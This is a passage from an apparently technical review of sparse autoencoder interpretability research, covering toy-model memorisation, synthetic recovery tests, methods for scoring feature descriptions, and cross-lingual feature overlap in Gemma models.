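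With small training sets, the examples had the predicted value of 2/*T* and the features had low values. With large ones, five features had clearly higher values than the rest. Their values were below the 2/5 that a perfect pentagon would give, probably because the other 9,995 features each took up a little space. At sizes in between, the network's loss on new examples rose before it fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Outside researchers Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn reproduced both the switch from examples to features and the rise in loss, although in Jermyn's runs the general features didn't appear until 20,000 examples, rather than 5,000.

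### How often a feature has to appear

Jermyn also investigated what determines the training set size at which general features take over. Changing weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small and might therefore limit how many examples the network can store, had no effect on this size. It depended on how often features occur, and general features took over once each feature had appeared about ten times. At a frequency of 0.001, that means about 10,000 examples. This pattern was less clean in networks with more hidden dimensions.

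In a later note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained the network with many different learning rates and found that the messy behaviour at intermediate dataset sizes was a failure of optimisation. The memorising solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, by which point each feature has appeared about 500 times. So the original runs seem to have reached general features at roughly ten occurrences per feature even though memorising still gave a lower training loss.

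The memorising solution also changed as the training set grew. Below about 1,000 examples, two examples rarely share an active feature, so each can have its own direction. Above that, overlaps make exact memorisation impossible, and the network instead represented clusters of examples that shared features, with one direction per cluster. A cluster direction is intermediate between a data-point feature and a reusable concept. It covers several examples, but only because they happened to resemble each other in one training set.

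A network can also represent memorised examples alongside general features. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network represented four general features and gave the repeated example its own direction in place of a fifth. Two or three repeats had no such effect.

A rough argument explains why. Suppose each active feature contributes *A* to the loss until the network learns it, and write *p* for the frequency of a feature and *N* for the number of features. Learning one feature then saves *A* on each of the *Tp* examples that contain it. Memorising an example that appears *R* times saves *A* on all of its *Np* active features, *R* times over. Memorising is worth more when

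$$R \cdot Np \cdot A > Tp \cdot A, \quad \text{or} \quad R > T/N$$

up to a constant factor. For 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, *T*/*N* is 3, which fits what Jermyn saw.

If an SAE recovered this network's directions perfectly, it would return four general features and one data-point feature. The data-point feature would be correct, because the network treats that example as a special case. Finding an instance-bound feature therefore does not show that an SAE has failed.

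### Memorisation in larger networks

Chris Olah, who co-authored the original experiment, tried a version of the dimensionality measure on a network with 512 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. He applied it to the training examples, so he didn't need to know the network's features. A few examples had a dimensionality almost 100 times the typical value, and these tended to be strange-looking outliers. Olah was tempted to think that the network had memorised them but called the evidence far from conclusive.

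The evidence from language models is less direct. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained models of different sizes on datasets of different sizes and measured how much information they retained about particular texts. On real text, the models memorised until they reached a certain capacity and then began to learn general patterns instead, which resembles the switch in the toy network. Most modern language models train on far more text than they could store, so this result suggests that they are well past the switch for the average text. But the study measured how much a model retains, and that amount could be the same whether or not memorised texts have their own directions.

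Two other studies suggest that memorisation in language models is less separate from general knowledge than in the toy model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorised noisy training examples in reasoning tasks. The components these models used for ordinary examples appeared to be a subset of those they used for memorised ones. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that reciting text word for word is entangled with general language modelling, which makes it hard to prevent without harming the model.

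This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a network handles a memorised example through a data-point feature instead of its general features. A weaker version could still be true, in which memorising uses the general components plus some extra ones, and the extra ones include a direction for the example. One way to test this would be to train an SAE on a model that has seen one document many times and check whether any feature fires only on that document. An SAE trained the same way on a model that never saw the document should have no such feature.

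### Recovering known features with an SAE

In one of the earliest toy tests of SAEs, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) built artificial activation vectors from known features and found that a simple autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered them. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* instead built its data from features that occur in set combinations. Its SAEs learned common combinations rather than the separate features, much as in the example of colours and shapes.

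Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that early tests were too easy because they typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions. Their test has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature has a random direction, and about 20 features are active in each vector, independently of each other. They trained four kinds of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which learns a nested series of dictionaries. All four had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the approximate number active in each vector, which are both unknown for a real network.

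They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always predicting the average vector. To measure recovery, they took each true feature and found the SAE direction with the highest cosine similarity to it.

In one version of the data, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had an SAE direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on every vector leaves less room for alternative solutions.

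In the other version, frequencies had a long tail, as they seem to in real SAEs. The most common features were active in about 6% of vectors and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others only 7–9%. Explained variance is therefore not a good enough measure of recovery even to rank SAEs. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

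In the long-tailed version, the percentage of features recovered can understate how much of the activity an SAE gets right. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If each SAE recovered exactly the most common features, TopK would miss only about 1% of occurrences, while the other three would miss nearly half.

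The recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues would lead us to expect this pattern, in which common features are found and rare ones are lost. The results with equal frequencies fit the theorem less well. Three designs missed nearly all the features, even though the dictionary had room for every feature and none was rarer than the others. The theorem applies to dictionaries whose reconstruction is close to the best possible, and training may not have found one.

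When an SAE misses a true feature, it is also unclear what it learned instead. A direction that matches no true feature could be a mixture of several, and would then fire on many unrelated inputs. That would make it closer to the polysemantic neurons that SAEs are supposed to replace than to a reusable concept or an instance-bound pattern. Korznikov and colleagues did not classify the unmatched directions. This would be straightforward in a synthetic test, because the experimenter knows which true features were present each time an SAE feature fired.

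*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports an even more negative result for the older design, ReLU with an L1 penalty. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and in most of the settings some features occurred only together with a "parent" feature. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with different settings and starting weights. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, yet none recovered the full dictionary. With a match defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, the SAEs recovered on average between 0% and 3.6% of the true features, depending on the setting.

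Training for twice as long made no difference at the setting where Plascencia tried it, and neither did switching to the usual small-batch training. The parent features mattered little. Doubling the dictionary to 512 features helped most and produced the 3.6%.

These SAEs were hardly sparse, however. Each vector contained only four to eight true features on average, but the SAEs used 75 or more of their own features to reconstruct it. With that many features, an SAE can rebuild a 64-dimensional vector from almost any set of directions, so the near-perfect reconstruction is unsurprising. The result shows that an L1 penalty can fail to produce sparsity over a wide range of settings. It is weaker evidence about SAEs with a low L0, which are the kind researchers normally use.

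### New combinations of known features

The tests above use the same mix of features in training and evaluation. A harder test combines known features in ways that were absent from training, as in the small example of the missing blue square.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues built this test at larger scale. In their training data, feature 1 occurs only with features from the first half of the list, while in the test data it occurs only with features from the second half. Every feature appears in training, so only the combinations with feature 1 are new. The researchers scored each method by the average correlation between the true strengths and the best-matching SAE features. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier, trained on the SAE's output, predicts whether feature 1 has a strength above 0.5.

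They compared the SAEs with sparse coding, an older method that works out the strengths for each vector with a solver (here FISTA) instead of an encoder. The solver needs a dictionary, and the researchers supplied one in several ways:

- With the true dictionary, the classifier was about 97% accurate on new combinations, for any number of features from 50 to 10,000. The information is therefore present in the vectors.
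- With a dictionary that sparse coding had learned for itself, by alternating between finding strengths and improving directions, the classifier reached 92% with up to 500 features. A linear classifier on the raw vectors reached 83%.
- With an SAE's dictionary, recovery was mostly about as poor as with the SAE's own encoder. Correlations were roughly 0.15–0.4, against 0.75–0.95 for the dictionary that sparse coding had learned.

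The failed swap suggests that the dictionary is the main problem. A direct comparison with the true features supports this, since the SAE's vectors had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions.

TopK was an exception when there were only 100 features. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and the solver reached a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations when it used TopK's dictionary. TopK's own encoder did much worse, and only about half of the features it activated were right, so the encoder was a large part of the problem. A feature could therefore have the right direction for steering and still be unreliable as a detector.

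With 5,000 features, TopK and sparse coding each lost their advantage, and neither learned directions close to the true ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the central unsolved problem. But their experiments on scale kept the training set at 5,000 vectors with 10 active features each, so each feature appeared about 500 times when there were 100 features and only about 10 times when there were 5,000. The failure could therefore come from too few occurrences of each feature as well as too many features. They also varied the number of examples, up to 100,000, but only with 100 features. In that experiment, extra data helped sparse coding and did little for SAEs. Repeating it with 5,000 features and several million vectors would distinguish between the two explanations.

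The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs in these experiments have the same weakness as Plascencia's. They activated about 90 of the 100 features on a typical vector when only 10 were present. Their failure on new combinations may be due more to a poorly set penalty than to the combinations themselves. TopK SAEs cannot fail in this way, so their results are more informative.

The experiments also give a rough way to judge how hard the other synthetic tests were. With *M* features and *K* active at once, the solver began to succeed with the true dictionary when the vectors had about 2*K* ln(*M*/*K*) dimensions. That is about 55 for Plascencia's data without parent features, where the vectors had 64, and about 200 for the data of Korznikov and colleagues, where they had 100. By this estimate, even someone who knew all 3,200 directions in the latter data could not reliably identify the 20 that were active.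 This suggests that the test is harder than its simple construction implies, but it can't fully explain why three SAE designs failed, because TopK learned almost all the directions from the same kind of data.

### From toy data to real activations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried sparse coding on two real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They trained classifiers on eight text datasets, for tasks such as identifying someone's profession or the topic of a news story. On Gemma, the average accuracy was 95.8% with sparse coding, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activation vectors. On Pythia, all three methods came within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

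The methods rank in the same order on Gemma as in the toy experiments with few features, but the differences are small, and the test does not involve new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. One could build a simple version by removing every passage that mentions both, say, chess and Portugal from an SAE's training text, then checking whether the features for each still fire on passages about Portuguese chess players. The language model would have been trained on such passages, so any failure would come from the SAE.

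In the synthetic tests, where activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions, an SAE can reconstruct the vectors well and still miss most of those directions. Whether it does depends heavily on its design. Good reconstruction is therefore not proof that features are real. The failure rate of real SAEs cannot be estimated from these tests, because the rate in them ranged from almost 0% to almost 100% with changes in design and feature frequency alone.

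Success on toy data does not guarantee success on real activations either. On real activations, TopK SAEs scored little better than versions with some parts fixed at random values, which Korznikov and colleagues take as a sign that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple data. However, TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark whose features are correlated in more realistic ways. When each SAE could use 100 features at once, the average similarity between true features and their best matches was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three. Nobody can measure how well an SAE recovers the true features from real activations, so TopK may have an advantage there that the available scores do not reflect.

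Some evidence suggests that the assumed data model is roughly right. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) developed measures that can distinguish sparse sums of directions from several other kinds of data, and tested them on synthetic vectors. By these measures, sparse sums describe the activations of several language models well, and significantly better than they describe control datasets. This supports sparsity and linearity in general, but it does not show that the features are independent, as they are in the data of Korznikov and colleagues, or that each has a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues found smooth curves for dates and colours, which calls the assumption of a single direction into question.

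*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* points out that the toy network of Elhage and colleagues has no task except to compress its features, so an SAE would naturally find the same ones. A language model has to predict text, so the match may not carry over. The post proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the true features. It mixes five SAE features with five invented ones that have similar properties, then checks whether the network's weights reveal which are which. The weights would reveal this in the toy network, because training visibly adjusts them to the directions of the features.

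## Reading the texts that activate a feature

The true features of real language models are unknown, so researchers usually read texts on which an SAE feature fires and work out what the texts have in common. Much of the argument for calling features concepts depends on this method.

### From activating texts to a score

Researchers run the language model and the SAE over a large collection of text and record how strongly the feature fires on each token. They pick some passages where it fires, cut each one down to a few words around the strongest token, and mark the tokens that activate the feature. A person or a language model reads these snippets and writes a short description of the feature. The researchers then test the description by having a reader use it alone to predict where the feature fires in other passages.

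*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a recent version of this method. It groups documents by how strongly the feature activates on them, with a separate group for documents where it doesn't activate. A language model reads ten documents from across the groups and writes a description of at most 20 words. It then predicts which group each of 50 documents came from, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual groups.

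Three other common ways to score a description are simulation, detection and fuzzing. Simulation, which Anthropic used, measures the correlation between predicted and real firing strengths. In detection, a language model reads whole passages and decides which ones match the description. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced detection and fuzzing to score descriptions with less compute, because SAEs can have millions of features.

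### Arabic script, DNA and the typical feature

For their first case studies, Bricken and colleagues chose contexts that a simple program can recognise, so that the test did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the texts. The Arabic program checks for characters from the Arabic script. The DNA program checks whether a string looks more like a random sequence of A, T, C and G than like ordinary training text. Bricken and colleagues then correlated each program's output with the feature's activation.

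| Feature | Correlation | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The program misses DNA written with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features fire on some Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature fires on the first part of split characters |
| Base64 (data encoded as text) | 0.38 | The program also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |

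The DNA feature recognized DNA better than the program did. Bricken and colleagues sampled texts where the two disagreed, and in all but two cases the feature was firing on real DNA that the program had missed, such as "TGG AGT". Unlike a detector of particular letters, the feature also fired on the characters before "TCT" in "5'-TCT", which aren't DNA but indicate that DNA follows.

Bricken and colleagues say they picked these cases because they are easy. Arabic script is recognisable from its characters alone, so a feature for it doesn't need to respond to the same concept across different wordings. Text about fantasy games, their example of a harder case, can't be recognised that way.

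To find out about the typical feature, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He read texts from the whole range of firing strengths, because a neuron with several meanings can appear to have only one in its strongest examples. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, with each interval covering one-eleventh of the range for that feature or neuron. The median for features was 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. Claude's descriptions also predicted firing much better for features than for neurons.

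This is good evidence that features are more specific than neurons. It is weaker evidence about sensitivity, because Jermyn read only texts on which the feature fired. The descriptions also fit weak firings less well than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's direction may be slightly off from the right one, which would matter most when the feature fires weakly.

### Why the strongest examples look so alike

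*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature that activates most strongly on texts about nuclear weapons and more weakly on texts that seem to be about international conflict in general. Someone who read only the strongest examples would label the feature too narrowly.

This effect can be large. Suppose the feature's strength averages 5 on 1,000 texts about nuclear weapons and 2 on 9,000 texts about other conflicts, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Among the texts with a strength above 5, about 500 concern nuclear weapons and 12 concern other conflicts. About 98% of the strongest examples therefore concern nuclear weapons, although only a tenth of all the texts do.

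Relying on strong examples alone can also lead to a label that is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both describe every picture on which it fires, and only the pictures on which it doesn't fire show that "animal" is wrong.

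Adding random texts that don't activate the feature seldom reveals that a description is too broad. If 0.5% of texts mention an animal and 0.1% mention a pet, a sample of 20 random texts has only about an 8% chance of including an animal that isn't a pet. In the other 92% of samples, "animal" scores as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by deleting half of a concept's labels or adding extra ones, either of which should lower the score. Only five methods passed both tests. Scores based only on strongly activating examples failed, as did those based on a mixture of strongly activating and random examples.

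The remedy is to include hard negatives, which are texts that nearly fit the description, such as passages about wild animals for a "pet" feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends this and also discusses checking whether the same description would fit unrelated features.

Even a high score can be hard to interpret. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Because of how the software chooses which tokens to mark, silent passages had an average of 3.6 marks and activating passages had 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and the text and only checks whether a passage has the number of marks that the software gives to silent passages. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on activating and silent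 passages, was 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut. When Chen removed it and retested one of them, its score didn't change. The descriptions also contain information about the features. On ordinary passages without such shortcuts, another model's predictions from them had an average correlation of 0.33 with the firing of 49 features, compared with 0.01 when Chen shuffled the descriptions. But a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in firing, much less than "84% accurate" suggests.

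### A neuron with a different meaning in every dataset

Two years before the first large SAE studies, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead. They used BERT, a language model from Google, to turn about 625,000 sentences each into a vector of 768 numbers, one per neuron. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, the researchers read the ten sentences with the highest values in a dataset.

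On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to represent questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia datasets, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. On the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, but only 14% of random sets of sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. A clear theme in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a direction for anything.

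Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close to each other and about the same thing. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so each has its own group of sentences at the far end of a direction. Annotators may also have imagined some patterns, since some annotators found far more patterns than others.

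To describe what a direction can represent, the researchers distinguish three kinds of concept:

- A global concept becomes more common along a direction, whatever the starting point.
- A dataset-level concept becomes more common along a direction only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it becomes more common.

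To find global concepts, "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" sorted sentences into fifths by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, so fewer than one in ten of the links found in one dataset held in all of them. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so BERT does have some global directions.

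The distinction also applies to SAE features, but a BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, while an SAE feature fires only when its score passes a cutoff. A feature can therefore pick out a local cluster by firing on everything beyond a flat boundary, even if stronger firing within the cluster means nothing. For an SAE, a global concept accompanies the feature's firing in every dataset, and a dataset-level concept does so in only one. A dataset-level feature would be the kind of instance-bound pattern that is tied to one training set.

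It is less clear how common the illusion is among SAE features. Jermyn's scores suggest that it affects them less than neurons, because he read the whole range of activations and still found a consistent meaning for the typical feature. But his texts came from the same kind of data as the SAE's training text, so a dataset-level feature could have scored as well as a global one. Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs with random feature directions get description scores close to those of trained SAEs, which suggests that the illusion also occurs among SAE features.

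### Looking for missed texts

A researcher could look for texts that a feature misses by collecting texts that fit its description and checking whether it fires on them. But if it doesn't fire, the description may be wrong. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by not using a description. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets on which the feature fires, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

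The method depends on the new texts being similar to the old ones. To check this, people compared 62 texts, each of which had failed to activate a well-described feature, with that feature's real examples. They rated 79% of these texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of other texts that did activate the feature.

With only ten texts per feature, chance could explain some of the 82 well-described features that fired on half or fewer of the new texts. If the texts are independent, a feature that fires on 75% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 8% of the time. It would score 0.2 or less only about once in 2,400 tries, so the 23 features that scored that low almost certainly miss many of the texts they should fire on.

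Across all 2,061 features from the same SAE, the correlation between description score and sensitivity was only 0.24. This is direct evidence that the quality of a feature's description only weakly predicts reuse. A description can correctly predict that a feature will fire on one kind of text and not on random text, even if the feature fails to fire on many other texts that fit the description equally well.

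Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with about a million. The same decline appeared in seven types of SAE on two language models. The averages exclude rare features and those that failed on shortened texts, which made up 51% of features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. The remaining features were probably simpler, so the real decline may be steeper.

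A high score does not show that a feature responds to meaning. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, the snippets and the new texts all mention watermelons, so a feature that only detects the word "watermelon" would get a perfect score.

### How a fixed budget of active features causes misses

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used paraphrases instead of new texts, checking whether features that were active on a sentence stayed active after it was reworded. The main experiments used TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model, with three dictionary sizes and three values of *k*, the number of features TopK can keep for each input. The paper defines rare features as those that fire on 0.5–5% of inputs.

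| *k* | Rare features still active after rewording | Inputs with a close cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

A cutoff is close when the last feature to make the top *k* scored less than 0.01 above the next one. A slight change in wording can then change which features are active. In one case, a feature ranked last of the 128 that TopK kept. After a rewording that preserved the sentence's content, it fell to 155th and became inactive. Among features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

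Reconstruction improved as *k* increased, so an SAE that scores better on the usual measure can have less reliable features. Dictionary size made almost no difference, with averages between 57% and 59% for the three sizes. This makes it less likely that *k* mattered only because the "rare" group contains different features at each *k*. That group changes because a larger *k* makes the average feature fire more often, but dictionary size also changes how often the average feature fires.

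Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with higher average sensitivity in SAEs that have more active features. Both results may be right, because the two studies count different activations. Tian and colleagues start mainly from a feature's strongest examples. Huang and colleagues count every activation, including the weak ones that barely make the cutoff, and a larger *k* adds many of those. If so, a larger *k* makes a feature's weak activations less reliable, but not its strong ones.

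The exact percentages should be read with caution for two reasons. The SAEs were trained on the vectors of single tokens, but the paraphrase test used the average vector of a whole text. Some features may also represent particular words, in which case they should stop firing when the words change. The evidence about *k* comes only from GPT-2, because the checks on Gemma and Qwen models did not vary *k* on its own.

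Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs with an extra penalty meant to keep a sentence's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the sentence is reworded. On new sentences, this raised the share of rare GPT-2 features that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The penalty helped slightly on Qwen and not at all on Gemma. So at least on GPT-2, some features fail to stay active because of how the SAE was trained, even though the language model still holds the information needed to activate them.

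### A census of high-level features

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of an SAE's features represent concepts. They picked 1,000 features at random from each SAE and, for each feature, found ten passages from ten different documents that activated it strongly. A language model judged the passages without knowing which SAE the feature came from. A feature passed if one concept explained at least six of the ten passages and no surface rule, such as a repeated phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them.

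The researchers compared ordinary SAEs, which process one token at a time, with SAEs that process chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The simplest chunk SAE, Mean-Chunk, averages the activation vectors in a chunk and learns to reconstruct the average. All the SAEs had 65,536 features and used the same training text and language model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| SAE | What it reconstructs | Features that passed |
|---|---|---|
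| BatchTopK | Single tokens | 17.2% |
| Temporal (encourages neighbouring tokens to share features) | Single tokens | 16.8% |
| Mean-Chunk | The average of a chunk | 34.8% |

With 1,000 features per dictionary, the margin of error is about 2 to 3 percentage points, so chance cannot explain Mean-Chunk's advantage. Averaging probably helps because the details of individual words partly cancel out, while the topic of the passage remains. However, the researchers constructed the average vector, and the language model does not hold it for any token, so a Mean-Chunk feature may describe a passage well without being a unit that the model uses.

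The 17% pass rate for token-level features doesn't measure how many are reusable. The judge had to treat named entities as surface rules, so a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature could fail however reliably it fired, and a reliable word detector would fail too. The test is lenient in other ways. A feature whose concept is present in only half of its strong passages still has a 38% chance of reaching six out of ten. And because the judge saw only strong activations, a feature could pass even if its weaker activations mixed meanings as those of the nuclear weapons feature do.

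## The same meaning in other languages, scripts and wordings

A feature that detects the word "watermelon" and a feature that tracks the concept of watermelons fire on the same English texts. Only the concept feature would fire on a Russian sentence about watermelons, which doesn't contain the English word. Several groups have therefore changed a text's language, script or wording while keeping its meaning fixed, and checked which features still fire.

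### Counting shared features

The usual measure is Jaccard overlap. If *A* and *B* are the sets of features that fire on two texts, the overlap of the texts is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between two texts is the number of features that fire on both, divided by the number that fire on at least one. Suppose an English sentence and its Russian translation each activate 20 features and have 12 in common. Then 28 different features fire in total, and the overlap is 12/28, or 0.43. An unrelated sentence that also activates 20 features might share 5 with the English one, for an overlap of 5/35, or 0.14. The comparison with unrelated sentences is essential because some features fire on almost any text.

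Jaccard values can understate how many features two texts share. When both texts activate the same number of features, the share of each text's features that also fire on the other is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), so an overlap of 0.5 means that the texts share two thirds of their features.

### Early examples from Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features. Several of these languages translate "Golden Gate" instead of spelling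 out its sound, so the feature can't depend on the English words. It also fired on images of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

Two features for computer code passed the reverse test, which keeps the wording but removes the concept. One fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English request for directions. It also fired on division by zero, where nothing is misspelled, so "error in code" describes it better than "typo". The other fired on the function name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when "bar" multiplied them. It also fired when "bar" only called another function that did the adding.

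These examples show that some features respond to the same concept across languages, media and notation, but not how many do. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature partly because it was easy to interpret, and called the Wikipedia test a basic check. They found sensitivity hard to measure because they had no unbiased way to produce texts about a concept.

### Serbian in two scripts

Translation changes the script, vocabulary and grammar together, which makes it hard to tell which of these a feature depends on. Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss.

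Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used 30 English sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and translated them all into Serbian in both scripts. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma models splits the two scripts into entirely different tokens, so nothing on the surface links the two versions of a word. Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and recorded which of 65,536 SAE features fired on the last token, where the model has read the whole sentence. (If that token is a full stop, it is the same in both scripts, but unrelated sentences share it too, so they remain a fair baseline.)

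| Serbian texts compared | Average, all models | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other script | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, other script | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentence, other script | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

On average, changing the script, which changes every letter, disturbed the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence. Karne presents this as the most striking result, but it held only in the three largest models. In the smallest model, rewording disturbed the features less, and in the model with 1 billion parameters the two were about equal.

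The trend with model size is much clearer when unrelated sentences are used as a baseline. In the smallest model, the feature overlap between a sentence and its other-script version was only 0.08 higher than its overlap with an unrelated sentence. In the largest, it was 0.44 higher. So the smallest model's features seem to respond mainly to a text being in Serbian, while the largest model's features depend far more on its meaning.

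Serbian sentences in Latin script and newly written paraphrases of them in Cyrillic had an overlap of 0.47, well above the 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Karne uses this result to answer the objection that the model has simply memorised pairs of texts. Serbian websites may publish the same sentence in both scripts, so a network could learn to treat the two strings alike without any general representation of their meaning. A sentence and a new paraphrase in the other script, however, are unlikely to have appeared together in the training data.

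That is good evidence against memorised sentence pairs, but weaker evidence against memorised word pairs. A paraphrase usually keeps some of the original's words, and a model that had linked each common Latin-script word with its Cyrillic spelling would also produce an overlap above the baseline.

### Separating script, wording, language and meaning

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a second study by the same researcher, used 300 sentences, ten times as many as the first, and varied more of their properties. The sentences came from news, children's textbooks and travel guides, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them and corrected the bad ones, including 29% of those in Serbian. The model was Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE of 16,384 features at every layer. The overlaps below are averages over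 all layers, and the last column converts them with the formula above.

| What changes | Texts compared | Overlap | Features in common (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English original and paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| All three | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
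| All three, and the meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

The most important comparison is between English originals and Russian paraphrases, which share almost nothing except their meaning. Detectors of particular words or letters could not produce the overlap in their features, which was three times that of unrelated texts. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then fell towards the output.

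The size of the overlaps varies with the model and SAE used. A dictionary 16 times as large lowered all of them, and on Llama 3.1 8B, with a different kind of SAE, the average for a change of script was 0.48 instead of 0.73. The general pattern held in both cases, but an overlap measured with one SAE can't serve as a benchmark for another.

The overlap between the English and Russian texts may also reflect a shared topic rather than a shared meaning. An unrelated sentence usually differs in both topic and claim, so a feature for "sports news" would raise the overlap as much as a feature for the precise event. Neither Serbian study included sentences that keep the topic and most of the words but reverse the claim, such as one in which a committee rejects a budget instead of approving it. Adding them would show how much of the overlap comes from topic.

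### Whether the labels still predict firing

Karne then asked whether a feature's label still predicts when it fires if the same meaning is written differently. The labels came from Neuronpedia, where language models had written them. Karne picked features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and kept those whose labels described content rather than spelling or language. If a label such as "musical instruments" is accurate, the feature should also fire on other versions of that sentence, and Karne counted a miss when it did not.

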